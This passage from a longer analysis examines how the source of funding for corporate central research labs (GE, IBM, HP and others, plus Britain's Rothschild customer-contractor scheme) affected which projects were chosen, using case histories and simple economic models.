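One researcher told Anderson and Butler that the money now had to come from managers lower down in the company, who had less to spend and shorter-term goals. Researchers spent more time preparing plans and presenting them to these managers. They also had to learn each business's critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a product will be finished, because that was where the businesses had money to spend. The researcher said that staying funded "certainly wasn't impossible" but took more effort.

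Projects became smaller and shorter and dealt with problems central to the businesses, according to Physics Today. The researcher whose first manager had never visited a business said that people now went twice a week. Nobody seems to have recorded the number of visits, the hours spent on proposals or the average length of a project, so these accounts show the direction of the change better than its size. It is also hard to say how much of the time spent on proposals and visits was wasted. Preparing a proposal takes time away from research, but visiting a turbine factory to sell a project may help a researcher improve it.

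### Head-office money returns

Jeffrey Immelt succeeded Welch in 2001. An R&D manager said that Immelt changed the funding formula because he thought the lab was doing "too much short-term stuff". In January 2002 GE announced that it would spend more than $100 million on modernising the lab's headquarters (GE, 2002). Head office also began to choose and fund areas for longer-range research, which it called Advanced Technology projects.

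When Anderson and Butler's team visited in 2003, the manager estimated that business units supplied 50–60% of the lab's funding, with head office and government supplying the rest. Some researchers still got all their money from the units. Later estimates put head office's share at more than 40%. If that includes the 25% for overhead, only about 15% of the lab's budget was available for long-range projects. This would fit one researcher's description of the increase in corporate funding as "somewhat, not a lot".

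Immelt also changed how the business units took part in decisions. Every quarter, the lab's new head, Scott Donnelly, invited the chief executives of GE's divisions and their technology advisers and marketing staff to a one-day strategy meeting. Head office pushed the businesses to ask for longer-term research instead of product development. Division heads became more like advisers than customers with complete control over the work. By 2004 GE did not expect many of the lab's projects to lead to products or services before the end of the decade.

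One researcher welcomed the chance to take a longer view but had already noticed a drawback: "I don't know the business as well as I did." Under Robb's rule, researchers had to understand the businesses to get paid. With head-office money, they could still visit the businesses, and Donnelly's meetings gave senior scientists a reason to talk to the divisions, but an individual researcher's salary no longer depended on understanding them.

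### How much was due to the money?

After the business units began choosing the projects in 1986, researchers noticed that projects became shorter and that they got to know the businesses better. Projects became longer again when head-office money returned in 2001, and at least one researcher started to lose touch with the businesses. A general drift towards short-term research could explain the first change but not the second, which makes the GE case more persuasive than a single before-and-after comparison.

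The GE case does not show that the source of funding was the main cause of changes in the lab's research. Welch and Immelt wanted different things from the lab, and researchers would probably have noticed this regardless of who paid for their projects. A business unit that followed Immelt's instruction could have paid for a ten-year project out of its own budget, with no change in the funding formula. The formula may also have been how a chief executive put his preferences into practice, in which case the source of funding mattered, but less than the decision to change it.

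The lab's priorities had already shifted once under the assessment, so central funding did not guarantee that managers would leave it alone. Wise writes that in the 1960s, two decades before Robb changed who paid for the lab, GE's faith in research weakened and a new generation of managers put more emphasis on results.

The later change is harder to interpret because GE's total R&D budget, most of which was outside the central lab, also rose, from $2.6 billion in 2002 to $3.7 billion in 2006. Markets and strategy were changing too. In 2005 GE committed to spending $1.5 billion a year on environmental technology by 2010, and much of that would have required long-range research under any funding rule.

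The interviews also cover how people worked more than whether the company benefited. They don't compare how many projects reached the market under each arrangement, or which opportunities the lab missed when the units chose the work. Robb had the narrower aim of keeping the lab open, and it survived Welch's twenty years as chief executive. It is impossible to know whether the units would really have closed it.

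### Since General Electric split up

The lab's headquarters still employed about 1,500 people in 2018, according to Power Magazine. In September 2022, GE announced that the lab would split along with the company (Palmer 2022, *Innovation Inside Our DNA*). GE HealthCare, GE Vernova (power equipment) and GE Aerospace (jet engines) would each have its own research centre.

GE Vernova became independent in April 2024. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the company said it expects to spend about $5 billion on R&D from 2025 to 2028, half on existing products and half on long-term innovation. Its research centre works with the businesses on shared programmes and also develops technologies outside the company's main markets. The shared work resembles a joint programme, although the centre and the businesses do not necessarily split the cost. In July 2026 the company opened an expansion of the centre near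 Schenectady, for which it paid nearly $100 million (GE Vernova, 2026). New York State added $9.6 million in tax credits and $6 million for site improvements. GE Vernova has also announced US Department of Energy awards to the centre of about $22.9 million for clean energy research.

Government money is much more important in jet engines. GE Aerospace (2026) reported that it spent $1.58 billion of its own money on R&D in 2025, while customers and partners, mainly the US government, paid another $1.41 billion. The company's share of the total rose from 41% to 53% in two years. These figures cover all of its R&D, including work done outside the research centre.

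The split has probably removed one old complaint, since the medical-scanner business no longer helps pay for jet-engine research. It has also made sharing results harder. GE's chief executive, Larry Culp, said in 2022 that the three centres would continue to collaborate, but a turbine engineer at GE Vernova who wants help from the jet-engine researchers now has to ask another company.

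## The 1990s shift at IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other companies

General Electric changed who paid for its lab while the company was making good profits, but IBM's lab had its hardest years when the company was losing money and the research budget was shrinking. IBM's business units were also paying for a growing share of the research, so they could be blamed for losses at the lab that the smaller budget would have caused anyway.

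### IBM before the crisis

For decades IBM paid for research with a levy on its business units, according to MIT Technology Review's *Old Dogs Can Learn New Tricks*. The lab reported to the chief executive and had departments of mathematics, physics and computer science, like a university. A scientist could spend a whole career on one class of polymer. Researchers often declined to help turn their discoveries into products, because that work would have left them less time to write papers.

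The IBM Fellows, a small group of distinguished scientists, had even more freedom. Joel Birnbaum, who managed research at IBM before running Hewlett-Packard's labs, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Joel Birnbaum Part Two* (2014) that they "came and went as they pleased". Some had only a salary and a generous travel budget, while others had staff and projects of their own.

The joint programmes, in which a product business and the lab each paid half, began in the 1970s. Praveen Chaudhari, a former head of science at IBM Research, gave much of the credit for the idea to James McGroddy, a physicist who had worked in both research and manufacturing and later became research director. According to the American Institute of Physics' *IBM Cuts Research in Physical Sciences at Yorktown Heights and Almaden* (1993), Chaudhari said that many of these programmes had started in the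 previous ten years and had served IBM very well. So the business units were probably paying for a growing amount of research well before the company was in trouble.

Chaudhari also said that a joint programme tied researchers to a product when the lab failed to see that demand for it was about to fall. This happened with bipolar transistors, which are fast but use a lot of power. IBM wanted them for its mainframes, the large computers that had long been its main business, and researchers worked on them with the factory at East Fishkill, New York. Meanwhile, personal computers and workstations were taking over much of the market. Some people thought that this work made IBM slow to adopt CMOS, a type of chip that needs less power and holds more transistors, and that the delay contributed to IBM losing its lead in RISC, a simpler processor design that runs on CMOS chips.

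RISC was largely the work of an IBM researcher, John Cocke, but Sun, Hewlett-Packard and other companies made a success of it while IBM's own version languished. Cocke was forgiving about this, saying that managers "had a goose that was laying golden eggs", which made it hard to pursue anything that competed with it. The old levy had paid for researchers who could invent a rival to the mainframe, but it could not make the managers of the mainframe business want one. Under joint programmes, those managers could commission more research on mainframes instead.

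A fully central budget might not have prevented the mistake, because IBM's top managers were also too optimistic about mainframes. The company also made the opposite mistake when it built a very expensive ring at East Fishkill to print CMOS chips with X-rays, a project that heavily involved its researchers. By 1993 it had no plans to use the ring for any specific product, because a new optical technique had made X-rays unnecessary for the time being.

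### The 22% cut

In 1992 IBM reported the largest loss that any American company had ever made. It cut its total staff by about 20% over 1992 and 1993. Departures had already reduced the research division from about 3,200 people to 3,000, and IBM planned to cut it by another 12%. Physics suffered most, and the American Institute of Physics reported that the number of physicists doing physics at IBM Research would fall from about 330 to perhaps 220 in one year. Researchers who volunteered to leave got two weeks' pay for each year of service, although IBM could refuse to let its most valuable people go. Among the physicists who wanted to stay, managers encouraged many to take up work such as software development.

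McGroddy told the staff he would limit "disconnected research", meaning basic research unrelated to IBM's products, to 3% of research spending. He said a scientist who only wanted to work in a tower and talk to peers should not find IBM attractive.

Louis Gerstner became IBM's chief executive in April 1993. He considered breaking up the research division and giving the pieces to the business units, but an early visit to the lab persuaded him to keep the division together. Another article in MIT Technology Review reports that McGroddy then reduced the division's budget by 22% over two years, or about $120 million out of roughly $550 million. He cut overhead and closed programmes he considered redundant or dead ends.

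Over the same period, Gerstner cut nearly $2 billion from IBM's total R&D budget of $5.1 billion. If the lab's $550 million was part of that total, development in the business units fell by about 41%, almost twice the percentage cut to the lab's budget. The lab's share of IBM's R&D would have risen from about 11% to 14%.

McGroddy's dead ends were sometimes hard to recognise. When IBM officially dropped a long-running line of semiconductor research, the physicist Bernard Meyerson and a few managers quietly kept his project going with borrowed equipment. They produced a fast chip made of silicon and germanium, and IBM later expected $1 billion in sales from the technology in 2001. At a 1998 event for summer students, one student told Gerstner that he would never join IBM because he feared a truly different idea would never be developed there. Gerstner told him to ask Meyerson, although Meyerson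 had succeeded by getting around an official decision.

### The smaller budget and the new payer

Business units do not seem to have caused the loss of physicists in 1993. Head office wanted savings, and McGroddy chose which programmes to close and set the 3% limit himself. None of the accounts mentions a business unit that stopped paying for basic physics, and probably few had been paying for it.

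Like IBM, Bell Labs was moving away from physics, materials and devices and towards software and services, even though AT&T's stock was doing very well and its head office still paid for research. The cuts at IBM went much deeper. Changes in the computer and telephone industries probably explain why both labs moved in the same direction, and IBM's losses explain why it moved so abruptly. Neither explanation requires a change in who paid for research.

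By 1999, after the crisis, IBM Research had a larger budget than before the cut and about 3,000 employees, nearly as many as ever. But Jerry Woodall, a former IBM Fellow, complained that managers had virtually eliminated curiosity-driven research in areas unrelated to current business needs. If a lack of money had been the only cause, some of this research should have returned when the budget recovered.

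The growing role of the business units may be part of the reason, but the people in charge had also changed their minds about science. John Armstrong, McGroddy's former boss, said that IBM had dared to ask how much science was enough and found that it could manage with less. Paul Horn, who became research director in 1996, replaced the division's motto, "famous for its science and technology and vital to IBM", with one that mentioned only IBM's future success, a change he could have made under any funding rule.

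IBM continued some long-range research. Anderson and Butler found that it budgeted about 15% of its research money for long-term, non-directed work around 2003. This category may differ from McGroddy's "disconnected" research, so the share did not necessarily grow fivefold, but the figure suggests that managers had loosened the limit once IBM was profitable again.

A budget cut can also make it look as if business units have taken over a lab when they are paying no more than before. Suppose head office gives a lab $60 million and the business units give it $40 million. If head office withdraws $22 million, the lab loses 22% of its budget, along with the long-range research that money paid for, and the business units' share rises from 40% to 51%.

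### How much the business units paid

According to Frederich and Andrews, corporate headquarters supplied all of IBM Research's money until the 1970s and only part of it afterwards. Jasinski (1998, *Assessing the Value of Research at IBM*) wrote that the division negotiated its yearly budget with headquarters. A few years later, MIT Technology Review reported that much of the money still came from headquarters but that "a significant and growing percentage" came directly from the business units. In August 2003, Horn described IBM's research as centrally funded (Taft, 2003, *IBMs R&D Work as One*). None of these sources gives a percentage for any year after the 1970s.

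The matching rule does limit the share of the lab's budget that business units could have paid, though. If IBM Research matched every dollar from a business unit with a dollar of central money, the units could have paid at most half. If 15% of the budget also went to non-directed research outside the joint programmes, they could have paid at most 42.5%. These figures assume that IBM applied the rule strictly, and they leave out money from customers and government. The limit may explain how Horn could call the lab centrally funded when business units were paying for much of its work.

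The direct payments seem to have affected how people worked. MIT Technology Review reported that business units worked more closely with the researchers because the money now came out of the units' own profit-and-loss accounts. But IBM made several other changes at about the same time, and some of them would have brought researchers and businesses closer together regardless of who paid.

### Two jobs for research managers

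One of these changes gave many research managers a second job. Each still ran an area of research, but also became the contact between the entire research division and one business. If that business had a problem, the manager had to find someone in the division who could solve it, even if that person worked outside the manager's field. Managers learned more about the business they represented, and it became easier to move discoveries out of the lab. The O'Reilly extract describes similar "relationship managers" at other companies, who reported directly to the head of the central lab.

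A contact of this kind could have helped General Electric's X-ray business, which consulted the central lab about its scanner only because the head of the business had once worked there. Under IBM's system, a business unit could ask a question without relying on a chance personal connection or first buying a project.

The business units also helped to evaluate the lab. Jasinski, who worked at IBM Research, describes a yearly cycle that began with a forecast of the next ten years in computing. The research division then set its strategy, negotiated a budget and, in the autumn, settled its technical plan for the following year. Every December it reported on seven items, including patents, outside awards, whether projects with a definite customer had delivered what they promised, and a survey of the parts of IBM it had worked with. The results affected the annual bonus of every employee in the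 division but did not directly determine its next budget.

If a business unit was dissatisfied, the researchers could therefore lose part of their bonus, but the lab would not lose money. IBM judged long-term science by its contribution to knowledge instead, so a physicist could succeed without a satisfied customer.

A manager told Anderson and Butler that every researcher at IBM needed a "story" connecting their work to the company's success. The connection could be remote, so Charles Bennett's work on quantum computing was acceptable decades before anyone could expect to sell a useful quantum computer. But some people could not come up with a story, and others left because they disliked having to provide one. The rule also affected hiring, since it was no longer enough for a candidate to be brilliant and likely to do something interesting.

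By 2003 the research division had five "strategy areas" that matched IBM's major business units, according to Spector's *IBM Research* (2003). About half the technical staff worked in the services and software area. That year Horn said that all of IBM's products and software began as joint efforts between the lab and the product businesses. He was speaking at a company event and surely exaggerated, but the lab had changed greatly since the time when researchers could decline to help with products.

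### Hewlett-Packard

Hewlett-Packard probably funded its central lab, HP Labs, mainly from head-office money before, during and after the 1990s. The direct evidence is thin, because the available accounts describe the lab's purpose, size and freedom but not exactly who paid for it, and they give no sign of a move to business-unit contracts.

Hewlett-Packard set up HP Labs in 1966 so that engineers could do research without having to find an immediate way to make money from it, according to the company's *Launching HP Labs*. The lab still worked roughly this way in the 1990s. Ed Karrer, a former co-director, told IEEE Spectrum in *Hewlett-Packard Splits Again* that the lab's mission was still to help the company grow by turning research breakthroughs into new businesses. Business units that could choose their own projects might not have paid to develop businesses that did not exist yet.

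The company's founders had also accepted that much of its research would fail. A scientist at Agilent, Hewlett-Packard's former instrument business, told Anderson and Butler that Bill Hewlett used to say researchers were not asking hard enough questions if more than 30% of research led to successful products. Agilent also kept a version of the "Hewlett Rule", under which researchers were supposed to spend 10–20% of their time on ideas without management support. Agilent officially set the figure at 10%, and researchers said that other work often took up that time.

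After 2000 Hewlett-Packard's managers wanted more from the lab. Spooner's *HP to Shrink Its Research Labs* (2005) reported that the company planned to lay off about 10% of its 700 researchers and close several projects. Hewlett-Packard spent $3.5 billion on R&D in 2005 but did not say how much of it went to the lab. A Gartner analyst told The Independent that the lab was autonomous and that its spending was separate from the product divisions' R&D spending. Fortune's *Turning an idea farm into a hit factory* (2007) put the lab's annual budget at $150 million and reported that executives thought the lab could do more for the business. If the company's total R&D spending had not changed much since 2005, the lab received about 4% of it.

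The lab's new director, Prith Banerjee, decided to concentrate on 20 to 30 large projects. He set up an internal board of senior technologists and researchers to help choose them, and brought in marketing staff to make inventions more likely to sell. According to Datamation, only about 10% of the lab's work had been "blue sky" research into completely new areas, and Banerjee planned to change the balance.

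Hewlett-Packard's lab was autonomous and had a separate budget, and its director could reorganise all its projects at once. These arrangements fit central funding much better than contracts, although the company may have collected some of the money through a levy or had some joint projects. If head office did pay, it could demand more commercial research without giving the budget to the business units. Management imposed the layoffs, the review board and the marketing staff.

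### From contracts to closing the lab

Other companies gave business units far more control. In 1982 Kodak's head office still paid for research, and its labs had wide discretion over how to spend the money. A manager told Anderson and Butler that there was "absolutely no linkage" between research and the people who brought products to market. Some groups worked on quite fundamental questions. When scientists elsewhere reported cold fusion and room-temperature superconductors, Kodak researchers tried to build them.

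Kodak reorganised into business units in 1986 and began to assign research groups to them. In 2003, head office still paid for a tenth of the research. This work was basic, but the researchers who did it were under pressure to make it relevant to a business unit. Many researchers wondered whether Kodak still did research at all.

Honeywell looked to the government to fund its longer-range research. Its researchers had once looked 10 to 15 years ahead, but by the time of the study they rarely looked further than five. If the lab expected a product within one to three years, it tried to sell the research to a business unit. For work that would take three to five years, it sought government money. The company required the lab to find outside funding if a technology would not reach a realistic prototype within five years. Outside money paid for some of the lab's most adventurous research. The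 lab bid for government contracts on Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of extremely cold atoms that might one day be used to measure rotation. The lab's director said that Honeywell itself would never have invested in them.

Texas Instruments closed its central lab in 1997, partly because the business units disliked paying for it. The company had moved silicon research out of the lab in the early 1980s, and since silicon chips were most of its business, the lab was left working mainly for the defence division. When Texas Instruments sold that division to Raytheon, the lab lost its main purpose. One researcher gave another reason, that Wall Street no longer expected large companies to have a central lab. The company moved its other centrally funded labs into the divisions and spent about $40 million a year on outside research, including work on manufacturing processes still five to eight years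 away.

Raytheon also sold its central research division in the 1990s, and in 2006 it gave up its share of Hughes Research, which had partly taken over that role. Raytheon's business units then funded its own research. When Anderson and Butler's team visited in January 2007, about a third of that research seemed to have a horizon of more than five years. If that is right, a company can do long-range research without a central lab, at least when government agencies pay for some of it. Raytheon's chief technology officer was nevertheless considering whether the company needed a central research division again.

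Corning returned to central control of R&D spending. During the telecom boom, analysts urged the company to concentrate on optical fibre, and in 2000 it spent 65% of its R&D budget on fibre optics. Its telecom sales then fell by two-thirds. By 2003 it was spending 70% of its R&D budget on areas other than fibre optics and looking for a new main product. Wendell Weeks, who later became chief executive, moved control of R&D spending from the divisions to head office. In 2007 Corning began to expand its main research site, aiming to start four new businesses per decade instead of two. Anderson and Butler do not say whether head office also supplied the money, so the change may have been more in who controlled the budget than in who paid.

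### Was the shift general?

People who studied large American labs in the 1990s had little doubt that business units were gaining power. Roberts (1993), in *Strategic Management of Technology*, surveyed the largest R&D spenders in the United States, western Europe and Japan, about 40% of which replied. He found that American companies were rapidly handing control of R&D to their business units. Giethoorn and Smith, in *Changing Research Cultures in U.S. Industry*, summarise a later study by Roli Varma, who interviewed 72 scientists and 18 managers at six central labs. Varma found that funding had moved to the business divisions and that short, safe projects had replaced most of the long and risky ones.

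European companies were under similar pressure. *Managing customer oriented research* (2002), which draws on cases including the engineering companies Siemens and ABB, argues that many corporate research centres may survive only if they follow the market's requirements, and that research needs enough independence from development.

In Roberts's survey, however, Japanese companies were moving in the opposite direction, taking control of research away from their business units. Anderson and Butler attribute much of the change in the United States to growing competition, particularly from Asia. But Japanese companies sold to many of the same markets, so competition did not force every company to make the same choice. Perhaps the two groups started at opposite extremes and were both moving towards the middle.

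According to the O'Reilly extract, the share of lab funding focused on business units rose to 70–80% at most companies. This seems to conflict with the 96-company survey that Argyres and colleagues used. In that survey, head office's share of the R&D budget usually stayed the same from one year to the next, and it changed by less than ten percentage points in nearly 90% of the yearly observations.

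The survey asked about a company's whole R&D budget, while the O'Reilly figure covers only the central lab, which is usually a small part of that budget. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on R&D, including $100 million on its central lab, and head office pays for no other R&D.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Head office pays the lab | $60 million | $25 million |
| Business units pay the lab | $40 million | $75 million |
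| Business units' share of the lab's budget | 40% | 75% |
| Head office's share of the company's R&D | 6% | 2.5% |

The lab's scientists would feel that everything had changed, but head office's share of the company's R&D would have fallen by only 3.5 percentage points. If the change took five years, the survey would show a drop of less than one point a year, and a research director who answered in round numbers might report no change.

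Another reason for caution is that the wording of the O'Reilly figure is ambiguous. Funding "focused" on business units could be money the units provide or head-office money the lab spends on their problems. In the second case, a company could reach 75% without any change in who paid. It is also unclear from the extract how many companies "most" refers to.

The survey began in 1991, so it missed the start of the reorganisations at General Electric and Kodak and came long after IBM had introduced joint programmes. The sample of 96 companies also includes only those that replied in many of the years.

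Still, the survey shows no general shift of American companies' total R&D funding from head office to the business units, though it should have detected one. Argyres and colleagues found that head office's share fell by more than 40 percentage points in nine companies and rose by that much in seven. The other 80 made smaller changes or none. There may well have been a general move towards business-unit money inside central labs, which is where the interviewers looked for it.

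Tight budgets cannot fully explain a shift inside the labs either. Anderson and Butler report that private R&D spending in the United States grew only 0.7% a year after inflation from 1985 to 1994, then 7.6% a year from 1994 to 1998. According to the O'Reilly extract, the rise to 70–80% came in the second half of the decade. If both are right, many companies tied their labs more closely to the business units when they had more money to spend on research.

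## Why the payer changes which projects are chosen

The move towards business-unit money inside central labs matters mainly because unit managers and research directors often want different projects, even when they agree on what a project would cost and what it could achieve. A unit gets only part of the benefit of most research, and its manager may have changed jobs by the time that benefit arrives. A research director hears less from customers and may care more about what other scientists think. The examples below use invented numbers, in millions of dollars.

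### Benefits to other units

Suppose a new coating would cost 10 to develop and would be worth 4 to each of a company's four business units. The company would spend 10 and gain 16. But a unit that paid for the whole project would lose 6, so no unit would sign a contract for it. If head office paid for the coating with a levy of 2.5 on each unit, every unit would have a net gain of 1.5.

In principle the four units could agree to pay 2.5 each without head office. But the project can go ahead even if one of them doesn't pay. If the manager of Lighting says the coating is useless to her, the other three units can pay 3.33 each and still gain 0.67, and Lighting gets the full 4 for nothing. The other managers can work this out too. If two of the four refuse to pay, the remaining two would have to pay 5 each for something worth 4 to each of them, so the project would not go ahead.

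One unit could also develop the coating and charge the others for using it. In *The Organizational Structure of Development and Firm Innovation*, Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) accept that such payments are possible but say they are very hard to arrange. The units would have to agree on a price before anyone knew what the coating could do, or argue afterwards about how much it had raised sales. Units also compete for head office's money, and Arora and colleagues suggest that a manager may avoid research that would help another unit claim a larger share.

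The chemical company Du Pont ran into the problem in the 1920s after giving its businesses their own research divisions. The cellulose division, rather than the paint division, invented a very successful lacquer called Duco. Using Duco on furniture required new resins, which Du Pont's central researchers had to develop. By 1928 most of the company's research was under central control again.

Often nobody knows in advance which unit will benefit. Suppose the coating will be worth 16 to exactly one of the four units, each equally likely to benefit. The company is still certain to gain 16, but each manager has only a one-in-four chance of that gain, worth 4 on average, and still refuses to pay for it. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, reported that independent company labs usually took on this kind of work, along with problems that affected several divisions.

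Nylon came from research that began with no product in mind. Wallace Carothers, a Du Pont chemist, was studying very long molecules when the researchers noticed that a rod dipped into one of the molten materials drew out a thread. Du Pont already had a rayon division, but its general manager was reluctant to pay for research on fibres that did not come from cellulose. A research manager complained in 1933 that the division had looked beyond its immediate manufacturing and sales problems only twice in about ten years.

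Jovanovic (1993) quotes an older argument that a company with many kinds of product has more chances to use an unpredictable discovery. Arora and colleagues, however, expect central research to be more common in companies with a narrow range of closely related businesses. Both claims can be true if what matters is how many of a company's businesses could use the same science. Du Pont's paints, films and fibres shared much of their chemistry, but owning an insurance business would not have made Carothers's work more valuable to the company.

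### Benefits after the manager has left

A project can also fail to find a buyer when all of its benefits go to one unit. Suppose the project will pay 30 in eight years. At 10% interest, that is worth about 14 today (30 / 1.1⁸), so the company should be willing to spend up to 14 on it.

The unit's manager has an 80% chance each year of keeping her job for another year, so her chance of still being there when the project pays off in eight years is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If she cares only about results that arrive while she runs the unit, the project is worth about 2.3 to her. She would prefer a project that pays 4 next year, which is worth 2.9 to her, although the company should value that project at only 3.6, less than the eight-year one. In effect, she discounts future payoffs at 37.5% a year.

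This manager is more selfish than most real ones. Some care about the business they leave behind, and a company can give its managers shares they must hold for many years. But Arora and colleagues note that unit managers move around and are rewarded mainly for their own units' short-term results, so the example is probably right about the direction of the effect.

Head office can have the same problem. A chief executive with a 90% chance each year of keeping the job has a 43% chance of being there in year eight, and would value the project at about 6. If it cost 5, the chief executive would approve it and the unit manager would not. If it cost 8, both would reject it, even though it would benefit the company. Central funding therefore lengthens the planning horizon only if the people who control the money expect to stay longer or have another reason to care about the distant future. A scientist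 who hopes to spend a whole career at the lab may have such a reason.

### Research that nobody uses

A research director with a guaranteed budget can pay for the coating and the eight-year project, but also for research that no business wants. Her staff may not know what customers need, and they may choose problems that impress other scientists. Arora and colleagues describe the second danger as the "capture" of a central lab by its researchers.

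IBM's scientists, for example, laid the foundations for relational databases, which store information in linked tables. According to Arora and colleagues, IBM's database business seems to have been unaware of the work until a start-up run by Larry Ellison, later called Oracle, used the scientists' published papers. A lab closer to the product would probably not have done the research.

Suppose the central lab wants to do a project that would be worth 30 if a business used the result, but the chance of adoption is 20%, so its expected value is 6. A business unit wants a project that would be worth 9 if used, with a 70% chance of adoption, so its expected value is 6.3. If the two projects cost the same, the company should slightly prefer the business unit's project.

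For projects of equal cost, the lab's choice is better when

value of the lab's project / value of the unit's project > unit's chance of adoption / lab's chance of adoption

Here the lab's project is 3.33 times as valuable, but the unit's project is 3.5 times as likely to be adopted. If the costs differ, the comparison should use each project's expected value minus its cost.

A slightly higher chance of adoption would make the lab's project the better choice. It has the same expected value as the unit's project at a 21% chance of adoption, and at 30% its expected value rises to 9. A company might raise the chance of adoption without changing who pays, perhaps by giving each business a contact in the lab, as IBM did. Letting the unit choose would also raise it, but the company would lose the more valuable project.

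The balance is different for development. Yang and colleagues argue that a central development group can save money by designing one version of a technology for several units, but each unit is less likely to use it in a product because it would have preferred a version suited to its own customers. Units that control their own development tend instead to duplicate work, paying for several versions of much the same thing. They cite a study of the detergent industry which estimated that Procter & Gamble could raise its profits while selling up to 20% fewer varieties, and Unilever up to 30% fewer. Local managers had designed products for their own markets without considering what the company could save by sharing them.

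### A matching rule

Head office can leave the choice to a business unit and still correct for spillovers by paying part of the cost. Let *C* be the cost of a project, *B* its total benefit to the company and *b* the part of that benefit that goes to the unit. If head office pays the share 1 − *b*/*B*, the unit has to pay the remaining *C* × *b*/*B*. It will accept the project if

*b* > *C* × *b*/*B*

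Dividing both sides by *b* and multiplying by *B* gives *B* > *C*. The unit therefore accepts exactly the projects whose total benefit is greater than their cost, which are the ones the company should want.

In the coating example, one unit gets 4 of the total value of 16, so head office pays 75% of the cost. The unit accepts because it pays 2.5 for something worth 4. If the coating cost 20 to develop, the unit would have to pay 5 and would refuse, as it should. The rule can also correct for a manager's short horizon. The eight-year project was worth 14 to the company and 2.3 to the manager, so head office would have to pay about 83%.

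IBM's one-for-one match set head office's share at 50% for every project, which is right only when the unit gets half the benefit. Under a 50% match, the unit would have to pay 5 for the coating and would turn it down. It would also have reason to accept a project that cost 15 and was worth 9 to the unit but 10 to the whole company. The unit would pay 7.5 and gain 1.5, while the company would lose 5.

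Even with the correct match, a unit that can do only one project may not pick the best one for the company. Suppose the alternative to the coating also costs 10, and is worth 12 to the unit and nothing to anyone else. Head office would pay none of the cost, so the unit would gain 2, compared with 1.5 from the coating. It would choose the alternative, even though the coating is worth three times as much to the company after costs. General Electric's forced contributions had a similar weakness.

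The rule also depends on honest estimates of *b* and *B*. Arora and colleagues point out that a unit may hide or distort what it knows when its interests differ from the company's. Suppose the manager says the coating is worth only 1 to her unit, and head office knows it is worth 12 to the others. The total now appears to be 13, and her share of the cost falls from 2.5 to about 0.8.

She can also exaggerate the benefit to the other units. If a project costs 20 and is worth 4 to her unit and 12 to the others, the company should reject it. If she persuades head office that it is worth 36 to the others, she will pay only 2, so she will accept the project and the company will lose 4. Head office could ask the other units whether they agree, but they would get 12 for very little and might support her claim.

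Honest managers often cannot supply the numbers either. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that researchers had often failed even to imagine the path their work would take, so they could not have given that path a probability. His 1959 survey has an example from the atomic bomb project. In 1942, the project's leaders decided to pursue five of several methods for producing bomb material at once. The method that had looked most promising early on did not produce much uranium until after the war, while one that had looked relatively unpromising produced material for the first bombs.

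Nelson also wrote in the survey that no one seemed to know the best size for a research budget. Without good estimates, some companies used a simple rule. In a 1948 inquiry by a manufacturers' association, about a quarter of the companies said they tried to keep research at a fairly constant share of sales, often 1.5%. A fixed match like IBM's is similarly crude, but it may be better than a precise formula based on unreliable numbers, because a manager cannot lower her share of the cost by giving head office false estimates.

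### Lord Rothschild's customers

The best-known argument for having customers pay for research comes from the British government. In the early 1970s, three research councils, for medicine, agriculture and the natural environment, received public money directly and chose their own priorities. In November 1971, Lord Rothschild, a biophysicist who headed a government policy staff, proposed that part of this money go instead to government departments to commission applied research.

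Under the customer-contractor principle, a department would state what it needed and pay for it, and a research council would do the work if it could. Dixon (1971) reported that the councils could not turn down a contract without a good reason that the department accepted, while a dissatisfied department could take its money elsewhere. The arrangement was close to a business-unit contract, with the Ministry of Agriculture in place of a product division.

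Rothschild did not want customers to choose basic research, and he did not propose changing most of the councils' funding. According to Hansard's *Government Research and Development*, he also proposed a 10% surcharge on contracts to support basic research, so a department that commissioned £100,000 of work would pay £110,000. He recognised that officials who were not scientists would need help describing what they wanted, so he proposed a chief scientist for each department.

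Rothschild's supporters argued that a department was often better placed to define a practical problem than scientists in an independent institute. Dixon, who had doubts about the scheme, agreed. The Earl of Bessborough, a former science spokesman, told the House of Lords that the councils were not accountable enough, because neither the government nor Parliament approved their programmes in advance. He repeated Rothschild's figures of £867,000 a year for molecular biology, £57,000 for dental research and only £14,000 for research on ageing.

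Lord Avebury replied that another witness had since corrected the figure for ageing research to one many times larger. Lord Shackleton added that molecular biology might have some bearing on ageing. Their objections make the scheme look harder to run than Rothschild suggested, because a department would struggle to buy the right amount of research on ageing if experts could not agree on how much there already was.

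Many scientists thought the councils' independence protected their freedom to follow hunches. Dixon doubted that civil servants could put a cure for rheumatism out to tender, and thought moving a quarter of the Medical Research Council's budget would damage work that no customer could commission. Sir Frederick Dainton, whose report on the councils appeared alongside Rothschild's, preferred to give departments strong representation on the councils' committees. Departments could then have told the scientists what they needed, but could not have withdrawn the money.

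Davies reports in *Rothschild reversed* that more than 400 people and organisations responded to the government's consultation, and 58% opposed Rothschild's proposals. The government went ahead in 1972. It moved 53% of the Agricultural Research Council's budget and just under a quarter of the Medical Research Council's to government departments.

In July 1974 a minister told Parliament that the applied research the government commissioned now fully followed the customer-contractor principle (Hansard, 1974). In medicine the principle was mostly not followed in practice. A parliamentary committee found in 1979 that the health department, which held the funds, had largely left its contractor, the Medical Research Council, to set the objectives and divide up the money. In 1981 the government ended the arrangement for biomedical research and returned £13.9 million to the science budget.

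The head of the Medical Research Council blamed the system's failure in medical research on the particular difficulties of biomedical work. Davies finds such explanations only partly convincing and argues that senior medical administrators in the department acted together to leave control with the council. The system lasted elsewhere. A government review in 1979 judged it favourably, and the Ministry of Agriculture wanted to extend it. The medical case is therefore weak evidence that funding research through paying customers cannot work, but it shows that giving a customer the money may change very little if the customer lets the lab choose the projects.

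Having many customers can also lead to small projects. Hansard (1977) records a speaker in the House of Lords worrying that the new system might produce too many small schemes and too few big ones. General Electric's researchers had a similar experience after 1986.

### Control and the case against paying customers

The main economic argument against relying on customers to fund research is that a private buyer has little reason to pay for knowledge that mostly benefits others. The argument is older than Rothschild's report. Nelson later said that his 1959 paper on the economics of basic research had looked at the subject largely in terms of market failure. Economists generally still presume that new knowledge would be underfunded without government support, a view that the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reaffirmed. Yang and colleagues apply the argument inside a company,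 where no single unit has enough reason to pay for knowledge useful throughout the firm.

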